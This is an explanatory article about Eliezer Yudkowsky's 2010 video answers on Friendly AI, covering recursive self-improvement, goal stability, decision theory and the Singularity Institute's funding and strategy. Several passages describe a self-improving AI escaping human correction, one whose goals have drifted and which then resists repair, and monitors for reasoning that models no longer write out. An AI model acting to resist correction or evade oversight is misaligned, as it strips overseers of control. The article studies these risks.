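# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2010 video answers to LessWrong readers on Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

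## The question-and-answer session and the institute behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small US charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2009, when he was the institute's main researcher, he filmed answers to 30 questions from readers of LessWrong, the discussion site on rational thinking that he had started that February. The videos went online in January 2010. Thirteen of the answers concern the institute and its aim of building what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI, a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it changes itself. He explained how he thought people could build one, who should do the work, what everyone else could contribute, and what he would do if he turned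 out to be wrong.

### Friendly AI and the first machine to improve itself

Most AI programs in 2009 did only one kind of task. Yudkowsky's subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research. An AGI could therefore work on its own design. A better design would make it a better AI researcher, so its next changes could go further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good called its possible result, a sudden steep rise in machine ability, an "intelligence explosion."

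When Yudkowsky announced the institute's charitable status in 2001, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he listed two kinds of AI among the things it studied. One was "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. The other was Friendly AI, which he then described as "goal architectures for benevolence".

An Unfriendly AI is a powerful general AI without such goals. It would pursue whatever aims its makers happened to give it. Yudkowsky expected that to destroy humanity by default, because an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to leave them what they need to live.

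He concluded that the first AGI to improve itself in this way would decide the future. In Answer 12 he imagined an AI making a billion successive self-modifications and becoming vastly smarter than its makers. By then nobody could correct it, and no slower rival could catch up. Its original goals would govern whatever came next, and its builders would get no second attempt. In Answer 9 he said that the AI that destroys the world is much simpler, since its builders can work to far lower standards. Friendly AI therefore had to come first, even though it was harder to make.

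Much of this depends on how quickly AI improves. If many AIs improved slowly and side by side, no single one would determine the outcome, and people would have time to notice mistakes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued with Yudkowsky about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for the sudden take-off that Yudkowsky expected. In the future Hanson expected, there would be many competing intelligences, and the first AI would not control the world. Yudkowsky's summary in Answer 22 was that this competition would drive existence down to subsistence level.

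### From proposal to transcript

The session began as a proposal by a LessWrong reader, MichaelGR (2009), in *A Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer*, posted on 29 October 2009. MichaelGR found Yudkowsky's appearances on BloggingHeadsTV, a site for filmed conversations, frustrating because Yudkowsky got too little time to speak and did not get to the things that LessWrong readers discussed. MichaelGR also wanted to watch him apply his reasoning techniques in "real time", and suggested that readers post questions and vote on them, and that Yudkowsky answer as many as he liked on camera. Yudkowsky replied, "I'd do it."

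Other readers were less enthusiastic. Several preferred text, which is quicker to take in and lets the reader skip around. One of them, gwern, was hearing-impaired and found the filmed interviews almost impossible to follow. Another reader thought the plan felt "too cultish", and Yudkowsky replied, "Give me a break." A third suggested questioning other regular contributors as well, partly to avoid the appearance of a following around one man. Most commenters were in favour, though, and the plan went ahead with Yudkowsky alone.

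MichaelGR opened the question thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on 11 November. Each comment could contain only one question, so that people could vote on each question separately. Questions had to be short and clear, with links to any online material they mentioned. The thread would accept questions and votes for at least seven days, and Yudkowsky could skip any question, however many votes it had. The thread had more than 650 comments by the time the videos appeared and has since reached 701.

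Much of that was argument, and one of the longest arguments did not lead to a video answer. Hanson asked why most academic experts in neighbouring fields who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not agree with his main claims. Yudkowsky rejected the premise, saying he knew of no academics who had even tried to consider the arguments except Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues. Hanson replied that surely some members of a recent panel on the long-term future of AI, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had considered them. Yudkowsky had not looked closely at the panel's work, but he expected to find snap judgements and no attempt to break the problem into parts and examine each one. He said he could listen to a serious analysis if somebody presented one.

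Neither man had much evidence about expert opinion. Hanson was relying on informal conversations with people he would not name, and Yudkowsky was guessing at the contents of a report he had not studied. Hanson argued more generally that disagreement from capable people is a reason for doubt, even if they have not explained their reasoning. Yudkowsky accepted this only for critics who knew his arguments and took them seriously, and he counted very few of them.

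Yudkowsky filmed his replies on 11 December, skipping some of the top questions, and sent the files to MichaelGR on 22 December. The post with the videos, also titled *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, went up in early January 2010, and a comment dated 10 January links to it. Only the fifth video exceeded YouTube's ten-minute limit, so MichaelGR put it on Vimeo.

For almost two years the answers existed only as video. In November 2011 the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced a similar session, and LessWrong readers argued again about video and text. This prompted a volunteer to transcribe Yudkowsky's answers, about 16,000 words, and post the transcript on 14 November. The volunteer cut filler words and false starts and put question marks where the sound was unclear. Quotations and answer numbers here follow that transcript.

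Yudkowsky is thinking aloud in the videos. He searches his memory for book titles, changes direction mid-sentence, and says at the end of Answer 2 that he would have done better in writing. The answers are good evidence of what came to his mind in December 2009, but weaker evidence of the exact position he would have defended in print.

### What the thirty answers cover

Twenty-two of the answers deal with AI, with rationality, or with how Yudkowsky read, studied and worked.

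| Subject | Answers | What readers asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Building a Friendly AI | 9, 12, 17, 18, 21, 26 | Whether he was after a theory or a blueprint; rougher methods; how soon an Unfriendly AI might arrive; his own progress and other people's |
| Helping | 5, 7, 11 | Careers and donations; advice for readers who wanted to save the human race; what would happen to the research without him |
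| Being wrong, and doing wrong | 22, 23, 24, 29 | What he would do if Hanson were right; why he would not manipulate people into supporting the institute; which machines might be conscious |
| Rationality | 13, 16, 19, 28, 30 | Teaching it to children; thinking about one's own thinking; his success at training others; self-deception; the most useful single technique |
| Reading, study and work | 1, 2, 3, 8 | His sources of information; recent books; a typical working day; teaching oneself |

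The other eight (4, 6, 10, 14, 15, 20, 25 and 27) are about his private life or side matters such as anime, a plot point in his fiction and whether infinite sets exist.

MichaelGR had proposed that Yudkowsky take the questions in descending order of votes. If he did, the numbering roughly preserves the ranking of December 2009, and readers were at least as curious about him as about his project. The first four questions are about his information diet, his bookshelf, his working day and his brain, and the fifth is about AI. Nearly all the voters were regulars on a site that Yudkowsky had founded, and few of the questions challenge the idea that superintelligent AI is coming or that it would be dangerous. The hardest challenges came in the comments underneath.

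### The institute at the end of 2009

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first official purpose, according to the tax forms quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the stated purpose also included supporting new research and fostering a community of researchers. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

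The institute had just changed leadership when the session took place. Tyler Emerson, executive director since 2004, left early in 2009, and in February Michael Vassar announced that he was president. Anna Salamon, a research fellow, spoke on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute that year and gave two presentations at the institute's own conference. Yudkowsky said in Answer 7 that Salamon and Vassar, not he, would be in charge of a push to publish in academic venues. Marcello Herreshoff, who was younger and less experienced, was Yudkowsky's partner in the work on Friendly AI. Ben Goertzel was research director, but his work for the institute was confined to OpenCog, an AGI project that it had helped to pay for. He stepped down in 2010 after the institute had moved away from OpenCog.

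The Visiting Fellows programme, new in 2009, brought in graduate and undergraduate students from AI-related fields to write papers and prepare talks. According to Timelines, many of them had first come across the institute through LessWrong. In Answer 7, Yudkowsky described an internship as room and board for a month or so, during which both sides could find out whether the visitor was any good at the work. Papers by fellows and staff in 2009 included one by Carl Shulman on arms control and intelligence explosions, which he presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy, and a mathematical one by Peter de Blanc on whether expected-utility calculations converge for a universal AI.

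Most outsiders who knew the institute probably knew it through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that it had started at Stanford in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The 2009 Summit took place in New York on 3 and 4 October, less than four weeks before MichaelGR's proposal. Thiel said on a panel there that he wished the people working on string theory would switch to AI or ageing. His remark prompted a reader to ask whether Yudkowsky really thought that clever people had only two legitimate occupations, working on the problem or getting rich to pay for it, and Yudkowsky's reply lasted ten minutes.

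*SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's examination of the institute's tax filings, found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue. The reader had expected many small donations. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending, so it would have had to cut programmes if it had lost one such donor.

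The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered the theft in November, the month of the question thread, and by December she was the institute's chief compliance officer. According to Civic Intelligence, a site that summarises charities' tax data, the institute's revenue in 2010 was about $910,000 and its expenses were about $640,000.

People outside the institute's circle were starting to ask whether they should donate to it. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions several requests for GiveWell's opinion of the institute. The writer had only read the two blogs and talked to Vassar by then, but GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011.

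### Two people and a notebook

Yudkowsky described a typical day of research in Answer 3. He and Herreshoff sat down together, opened a notebook and stared at it. One of them proposed something and the other looked for the flaw. Sometimes they sat in silence, or reached the end of a line of thought, went blank, and had to find another. They worked this way for two or three hours, had lunch, and then did two or three hours more.

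Yudkowsky took the next day off to recover or, if he could manage it, to read mathematics. He had found that he could not do this work productively two days in a row, and he said he felt no guilt about taking the time off. Herreshoff needed less rest, which Yudkowsky suspected was partly because Herreshoff was not yet confronting the hardest parts of the problem as directly.

When he filmed the answers, though, Yudkowsky was mostly planning a book with the working title *The Art of Rationality*. For a long stretch he had written about a post a day on reasoning, first for Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong, and he had finished the series in April 2009. That summer he had what he called in Answer 18 "a decent season of work with Marcello", and then he turned to the book. He had not begun to write it. He was going back through his posts with mind-mapping software to work out what he had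 said and how the points fitted together, because he wrote unacceptably slowly without a daily deadline and hoped that a thorough plan would help. He said in Answer 8 that after finishing the book he would need more time off to study the mathematics he expected Friendly AI to require.

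## How should a Friendly AI be built? Theory before working systems

Yudkowsky expected to need that mathematics because he did not plan to build a rough AI and then refine it. In Answer 9 he replied to a reader who could not tell whether the institute wanted an abstract theory or blueprints. He wanted blueprints, but he expected to reach them through theories that no computer could run: "You start with a precise, impractical AI and go to a precise, practical AI." He did not think anyone could get there by starting with an imprecise AI. The builders needed a precise theory, his phrase for a mathematical account of intelligence and goals exact enough to show in advance what an AI will do.

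### AIXI, an exact theory that no computer can run

The reader had offered AIXI as a comparison. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, devised it as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. According to the introduction to his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Marcus Hutter*, AIXI combines Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and reinforcement learning. Kolmogorov complexity measures data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next by considering every program that fits the data so far and favouring the short ones. Reinforcement learning is learning to act in ways that collect reward.

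At each step, an AIXI agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. To choose its next action, it considers every program that would have produced its whole history so far. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^(-*n*), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The agent works out what each program would return for each possible course of action, and picks the action with the highest weighted total reward. No real machine can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can determine which of them will finish running.

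AIXI can still be useful as a standard against which to compare practical designs. Goertzel (2010), of the OpenCog project, took it to suggest that a mind with few resources has to rely on specialised techniques, while a mind with more can search more of the possibilities and depend less on its biases. He was not sure this was the best way to read AIXI. Hutter's definition also leaves open what the reward should be. This was a large gap for Yudkowsky's purpose, because a precise theory of Friendly AI would have to be as exact about goals as AIXI is about prediction.

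### Why not experiment first?

Yudkowsky conceded that building something first and letting the theory follow, as many researchers would, had worked a number of times in the history of science, but he said that inventing the mathematics first had also worked. He thought AI already had plenty of unexplained observations, from decades of programs for particular tasks and from human beings, whom he counted as a kind of imprecise AI. In Answer 12 he added that people kept writing ad hoc programs because it was easier than mathematics and brought them papers and prestige. The institute would not pay for more such programs. He had no objection to running a program if the experimenter knew what the result would show.

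His model of good theory was the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the mathematics of causal networks. In such a network, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to their effects. A full table of joint probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables needs more than a billion entries, but if no variable has more than three direct causes, the network needs at most 240 numbers. The arrows also distinguish observing a variable from changing it. A falling barometer is a sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Yudkowsky wanted "thunderbolts of enlightenment" like this about intelligence as a whole, and he thought most papers full of Greek letters contained none.

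He also thought that understanding mattered far more than computing power. In Answer 9, he said that people imagine a country-sized computer or a Manhattan Project because they do not understand the problem and so want to throw something huge at it. In the question thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a reader called mormon2 had objected that the institute could not afford the hardware for a human-level AI. Another reader, CannibalSmith, calculated that at 10,000 simulated neurons per supercomputer, a brain of 100 billion neurons would need ten million supercomputers, at a cost of about $13 trillion. Yudkowsky's whole reply to mormon2 was "And so the utter difference of working assumptions is revealed." He did not intend to copy a brain neuron by neuron, as the calculation assumed.

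In Answer 9, Yudkowsky supposed that the world had been saved and reasoned backwards to what must have happened earlier. He concluded that somebody must have built a Friendly AI, that they must have had a precise theory to do it, and that a small group must therefore have spent years on the mathematics first. This is a reasonable way to find out what success requires, but it gives no reason to think that people can find such a theory, or that they can find it before someone else builds an AGI without it.

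### A billion changes

Yudkowsky demanded precision because of recursive self-improvement. He said an AI could get safely through the billion changes described in Answer 12 only if its builders worked to a very exact standard. He gave no figures, but suppose, as an illustration, that each change has the same small, independent probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive a billion changes is then (1 - *p*)^(10^9), or about e^(-*p* × 10^9).

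| Chance that one change corrupts the goals | Chance that the goals survive a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion (10^-10) | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) | 99% |

Testing could not establish reliability like that. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 100 billion, a tester would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. A proof could do better. In the same answer, Yudkowsky illustrated the kind of perfection he wanted with a program that searches for proofs. It may take an unpredictable time to find one, but its designer can still know that anything it accepts as a proof is valid. Similarly, the AI's builders would not need to know how fast it would improve or what it would invent, provided they were sure that it would accept only changes that preserved its goals.

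The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption of independence, though, and it is probably wrong, because errors in software tend to share a cause. For example, there might be one chance in a thousand that the AI's method of checking changes is flawed. Each change would have a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals if the method were flawed, and no chance otherwise. The average risk per change would still be one in a billion, but the chance of survival would be 99.9% instead of 37%. In this example, nearly all the danger lies in whether the builders got the checking method right at the start, and the number of changes hardly matters. The risk might also shrink as the AI became better at checking its own work. If the first change carried a risk of 0.1% and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%.

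Correcting errors along the way would also help. A check that caught and reversed 99 out of 100 corruptions would cut the risk from each change from one in a billion to one in 100 billion, and raise the overall chance that the goals survive from 37% to 99%. An AI that cared about its goals would have reason to run such checks itself. But once its goals had changed, it would judge any repair by the new goals and would want to prevent it. The check would have to come from a part of the system that the error had not reached, or from people, who can do it only while they still understand the system and can stop it. Yudkowsky expected that period to be very short. Someone who expects slow improvement has much less reason to demand a proof before starting.

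### What he had to show for it

In Answer 18, Yudkowsky was asked about his progress over the last five years and could point to one published result, timeless decision theory. It concerns choices like Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s. In that problem, a very reliable predictor fills two boxes and leaves before you choose. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

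If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000). People who take both receive $11,000 on average (0.01 × $1,000,000, plus the certain $1,000). Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, still recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

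Yudkowsky's theory favors taking only one box. To predict your choice, the predictor must have worked out what your way of deciding would produce, so your decision and its prediction are in effect two runs of the same computation. The theory therefore recommends choosing as though you were settling the result of that computation wherever it runs. Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the predictor only rewards a disposition to choose badly. The theory was also incomplete, because Yudkowsky had no exact account of what it means to suppose that a fixed computation had given a different result.

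An AI could face this problem regularly, because others can copy a program or read its code to predict what it will do. An AI that followed causal decision theory and expected to meet such predictors would do better by rewriting itself in advance to follow a different rule. Its designers could not rely on the rule they had given it, so a precise theory has to start from a rule that the AI would keep.

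In Answer 21, a reader asked who was the most interesting person trying to solve Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said that most people who try something like this are trying to solve AI rather than Friendly AI. Among those working without the institute's supervision, he named Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for electronic money. Dai had posted a related proposal, updateless decision theory, to LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows this theory chooses the best plan for every situation it might face, then keeps to that plan even after it learns which situation it is in.

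Under the videos in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a commenter, apparently Dai, applied this to the question of whether we live in a simulation. The commenter suggested that you regard yourself as all of your copies at once, simulated or not, and decide for all of them without assigning a probability to being any particular one. A later commenter described a problem case, a device that would give you pleasure if you are simulated and pain if you are not. Whether to switch it on seems to depend on the probability that the theory avoids assigning. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky's theory and Dai's were identical, different, or the same idea at two stages of development.

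Yudkowsky would not name the problem he had worked on with Herreshoff over the past year. He said they now had a formal explanation of what they wanted to do and why the obvious way failed, plus one "hack" that lacked some of the properties of a real solution. It was probably the problem the two men described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), since that paper also has an obvious method, a formal reason why it fails, and partial ways around it.

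The tiling problem is about self-trust. An AI that acts only when it has proved, in some formal system, that the action is safe is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, only that the successor will have proved each action safe. To approve the design, it therefore needs to prove that whatever the system proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this for every statement, because it would then prove every statement, including contradictions.

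One way around the theorem is to give the successor a slightly weaker system, one that can prove less, which the original AI can prove sound. Each later successor would then need a weaker system still, so an AI that planned a billion changes would have to start a billion levels up. A real AI might not run into this problem, since people improve their own methods without proving that their reasoning is sound. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, did not agree that people in AI widely acknowledged this kind of self-reference as an important problem.

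### Results he would not discuss

Yudkowsky said in Answer 18 that most of the real progress consisted of "things I'd rather not talk about". A commenter could think of only two plausible reasons for not discussing it. The first was that someone might misuse the work, but the commenter argued that an altruist should be pleased if a rival used it to finish a Friendly AI first, and that the people most likely to study it already took the danger seriously. The second was that publication might hurt Yudkowsky or the cause, because the work was unimpressive so far or because he might feel bound to defend ideas he would otherwise drop.

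The one-sentence reply underneath was that all Friendly AIs are AGIs, and that most of the problem is "solving the AGI problem in particular ways". Yudkowsky had said much the same in an earlier blog discussion with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. If that is right, almost any real advance towards a Friendly AI is also an advance towards an Unfriendly one, which needs less care to build. Secrecy then makes sense, and this risk is why Yudkowsky wanted a small group to hold the theory. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside the group could tell a breakthrough from a mistake. Mormon2 had warned in the question thread that people who shut out outside influence often end up with ideas "riddled with problems" that an outsider would have spotted.

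### Goertzel and the case for building something

In Answer 26, Yudkowsky said he could not think of any published work on AGI that escaped the errors he had described on LessWrong. He admired plenty of ordinary AI, including Pearl's work and the statistical methods used in robotics, and blamed the failure of AGI work on an extreme selection effect. He argued that a sensible academic with a good partial solution would call it AI to protect their reputation, so the people who advertised AGI were mostly those who wrongly believed they had solved the whole problem.

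One of those people held the title of research director at his own institute. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published his side that October, after readers sympathetic to the institute had filled the comments on a post about his OpenCog project. Some of them hoped the project would fail so that it would not kill everybody. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

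1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it Friendly, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

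Goertzel found the first premise plausible. On the second, he thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a sudden take-off was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on the fourth premise. A LessWrong reader objected that Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. The reader said the worry was less that roughly human values would drift than that programmers would never manage to put them into a machine, because they underestimated how complicated those values are.

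Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, which scientists revise, and that "safety" is too vague to write down as a mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, was closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed instead that people make early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and use what they learned to decide what to do next, including whether to stop.

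Yudkowsky and Goertzel differed mainly over whether there would be a period when AIs were capable enough to teach people something but still weak enough to control. Yudkowsky said in Answer 12 that rough experiments were probably not very dangerous in 2009 because the programs were weak, but that nobody should run them on an AI strong enough to be dangerous. If AI passes quickly from weak to dangerous, experiments are either uninformative or fatal. Goertzel expected the period in between to last years.

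Legg's more practical objection was that the institute was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small group among many, was attempting a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later LessWrong post, concluded that a team willing to use imperfect techniques would beat one that relied on pure theory, so the world needed imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs. Yudkowsky could not say how long the theorists had. In Answer 17 he refused to give a date for Unfriendly AI and said only that his own behaviour did not suggest "that we can safely take until 2050". He thought its most likely source was start-ups, hedge funds and other commercial developers, ahead of academics and the military.

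### What became of the programme

He was right on that last point. Companies built the general AI systems now in use by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Nobody derived these systems from a precise theory, and nobody fully understands how they work. Computing power and new experiments both mattered far more than Yudkowsky had allowed. The observations available in 2009 did not show how much general ability would come from training such networks at large scale. Goertzel's middle period also arrived, at least for a time, as researchers studied one generation of models after another and used the results in making the next. This work has not produced the solid theory he hoped for.

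The institute published more of its mathematics after 2013. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The method is a good example of the first stage in Answer 9 because it is exact but far too slow to use, and no practical AI followed. In 2018 the institute, by then called MIRI, made its new research secret by default, and in 2020 it announced that the work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a few years would not be enough to solve the problem, and that he would put his hope in making people more intelligent. In the *Transcript* of another session from that year, the interviewer attributes this line to a MIRI executive director: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

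Yudkowsky still makes his old case against imprecise AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, apply it to systems that now exist. They argue that developers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, and so cannot know what goals they have given the AIs.

Other researchers have tried to work out how a finished network works, an approach Yudkowsky had ruled out. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written with Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, reported that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult,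 and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey calls these monitors more urgent than before because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer of its faults.

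## How could people help? Donations and a small research team

Yudkowsky asked readers to rethink their careers and give away much of their income for Friendly AI, but he would not say how long they had. He said in Answer 17 that any date he gave would be a number pulled out of thin air. Judging by his conduct, he did not expect an Unfriendly AI to kill him the next day, but he also did not think it safe to take until 2050.

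Michael Vassar, the institute's president, was less reluctant to give estimates. In the question thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he put the chance of a non-Friendly general AI at slightly under 10% by 2030 and slightly over 85% by 2080, if civilisation carried on more or less as before.

Yudkowsky thought the odds were getting worse with time, so the danger in any one year should rise for as long as nobody has built an Unfriendly AI. But the world can end only once, so if it has probably ended by a certain date, little probability remains for later years. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on. The chance that the disaster happens in a given year is that year's risk multiplied by the chance of having survived all the earlier ones.

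| Year | Risk if the world has survived so far | Chance that the disaster first happens in this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 15% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 20% | 2.6% |

The last column peaks at about 6% in year ten. It is lower in year 20 because the world would probably have ended before then, though anyone still alive would face twice the danger of year ten.

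He guessed that commercial developers, from hedge funds to Google, were more likely to build a general AI than academics or the military, because they make unusual new AIs to meet a business need. But academics can try speculative ideas, and the military can hire clever people and give them a lot of computing power. He thought ordinary industries such as car making were unlikely to build one because they mostly automate familiar processes. He also doubted that a general AI would emerge by accident from narrower programs, because people trying to build one would get there sooner.

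At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund. Universities cannot afford to train models of that size. Yudkowsky did not mention the possibility that people worried about AI would start some of these companies, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### "Crunch time"

In Answer 5 Yudkowsky agreed, with small qualifications, that intelligent people should either work on the problem or get rich to pay for it, and he asked why the reader had limited this to intelligent people. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said, comparing it to the hour before a final exam. He said it might last a decade or thirty years. He believed that a future civilisation spread across many galaxies depended on what people did during that time, and he could find nothing in the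 present worth giving up any part of that future for.

He admitted that very few people could live like that, and that he was not one of them. He held doors open for old ladies because he stopped working properly if his altruism was all theory. He asked only that people think about where the next dollar or hour should go. He thought the world put so little effort into Friendly AI that one more person would do more good there than in art or string theory.

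He did not want billions of dollars to arrive at once, though. He thought few people could work sensibly on a problem when they don't quickly find out that they are wrong, and he expected so much money to attract prestigious people who would drown out the sane ones. But he said the institute could use more money now that Vassar was running it.

He then imagined a 15-year-old, some years after a Friendly AI has saved the world, asking what you were doing when everything was at stake. You say that you were creating art to inspire people to fight global warming, and the child asks, "What's global warming?" The story depends on a Friendly AI arriving and solving everything else. If nobody builds any superintelligence for sixty years, 15-year-olds will still know what global warming is.

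The same reader had pointed out that Newton and Darwin helped people reach the point where they could see the problem, and that string theorists might be helping in some equally unforeseen way. Yudkowsky did not answer this. He could have said that such benefits take generations to arrive, but that reply depends on his belief that time was short, which he had declined to quantify.

### Earning and giving

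In Answer 7, Yudkowsky told readers to find whatever they were best at. Those best at inventing the mathematics of AI should work for the institute, and those best at investment banking should go to Wall Street and send the institute as much money as they could bear to. People who knew the subject and could write papers at a reasonable pace, for modest pay, might help the institute's effort to publish in academic journals.

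This is ordinary specialisation, and he thought of money as stored labour. But he knew that giving money feels different from giving labour. Experiments have found that people can become less cooperative when someone offers them a dollar, because payment makes a favour feel like a business transaction. He thought this was partly why supporters kept asking whether they could give something other than money.

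Yudkowsky gave the example of a banker who earns $500,000 a year. The banker could live on $50,000 and give $450,000, but hardly anyone would want to copy that. Living on $100,000 would reduce the gift to $400,000 but might persuade more colleagues to do the same. The second plan raises more money overall if it attracts over 12.5% more donors, since 450,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1.125.

Yudkowsky said none of the institute's Wall Street donors gave close to this share. The sums also leave out tax. US law then let people deduct charitable gifts only up to half of their income, so the banker would have owed more than $50,000 in federal tax on the remaining income of roughly $250,000.

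A few years later the Oxford charity 80,000 Hours popularised the same idea as "earning to give". By 2015 it recommended this to only a small proportion of people, partly because many of the organisations it wanted to support found it harder to hire good staff than to raise money.

The institute had trouble finding researchers from the start. Anna Salamon was earning $36,000 a year there in early 2011, according to notes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that salary, a gift of $400,000 would have paid eleven people for a year, but the institute would still have had to find them. In the question thread, Vassar guessed that 20% of Americans could give away more than a quarter of their income without serious consequences, and that almost nobody could do Friendly AI research or even recognise a person who could. Another reader disagreed with the second part,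 arguing that there was no established field yet, so a good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as much as anyone. The reader thought people lacked material to learn from.

### The basement

This earning and publishing was meant to support a very small team. Yudkowsky said in Answer 7 that saving the species comes down to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". He was speaking metaphorically, but he did want the number to be small. In Answer 9 he said that the group could not include a defector who might use its theory to throw together an AI that destroyed the world.

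A larger team is much more likely to include a defector. If each member has an independent 1% chance of defecting, the chance that everyone stays loyal is 91% for nine people, 37% for a hundred, and 0.004% for a thousand.

Finding the nine people required publicity, which could also help competitors. In 2010, for example, the founders of DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

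Such a small team also depended heavily on each member. When a reader asked what would happen if a meteorite killed Yudkowsky, he replied in Answer 11 that Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, his research partner, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Herreshoff might grow into the role himself, but Yudkowsky would not rely on it. He knew of nobody else who could do it, and said that if he had, they would already be working together. The plan therefore depended on finding a successor, and by late 2011 his years of blogging had not brought the institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher.

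A basement team is useful only if it can get far ahead of everyone else. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one self-improving AI might get that far ahead in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate innovations, which rivals copy and sell to one another, so no single project would pull far ahead.

So far, progress has looked more like Hanson's view. It has taken companies with thousands of employees, and several of them are nearly tied for the lead. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AIs that can redesign themselves without human help, and a close race before such AIs exist does not settle what happens afterward.

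His idea of the right team also grew. In Answer 9 he had dismissed talk of a Manhattan Project. Some years later, the science writer John Horgan invited him to speculate in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he proposed "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", with salaries to match the top hedge funds. Researchers there could work on parts of the AGI problem without publishing them, though he saw roughly zero hope of the project happening.

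### Why were the experts not convinced?

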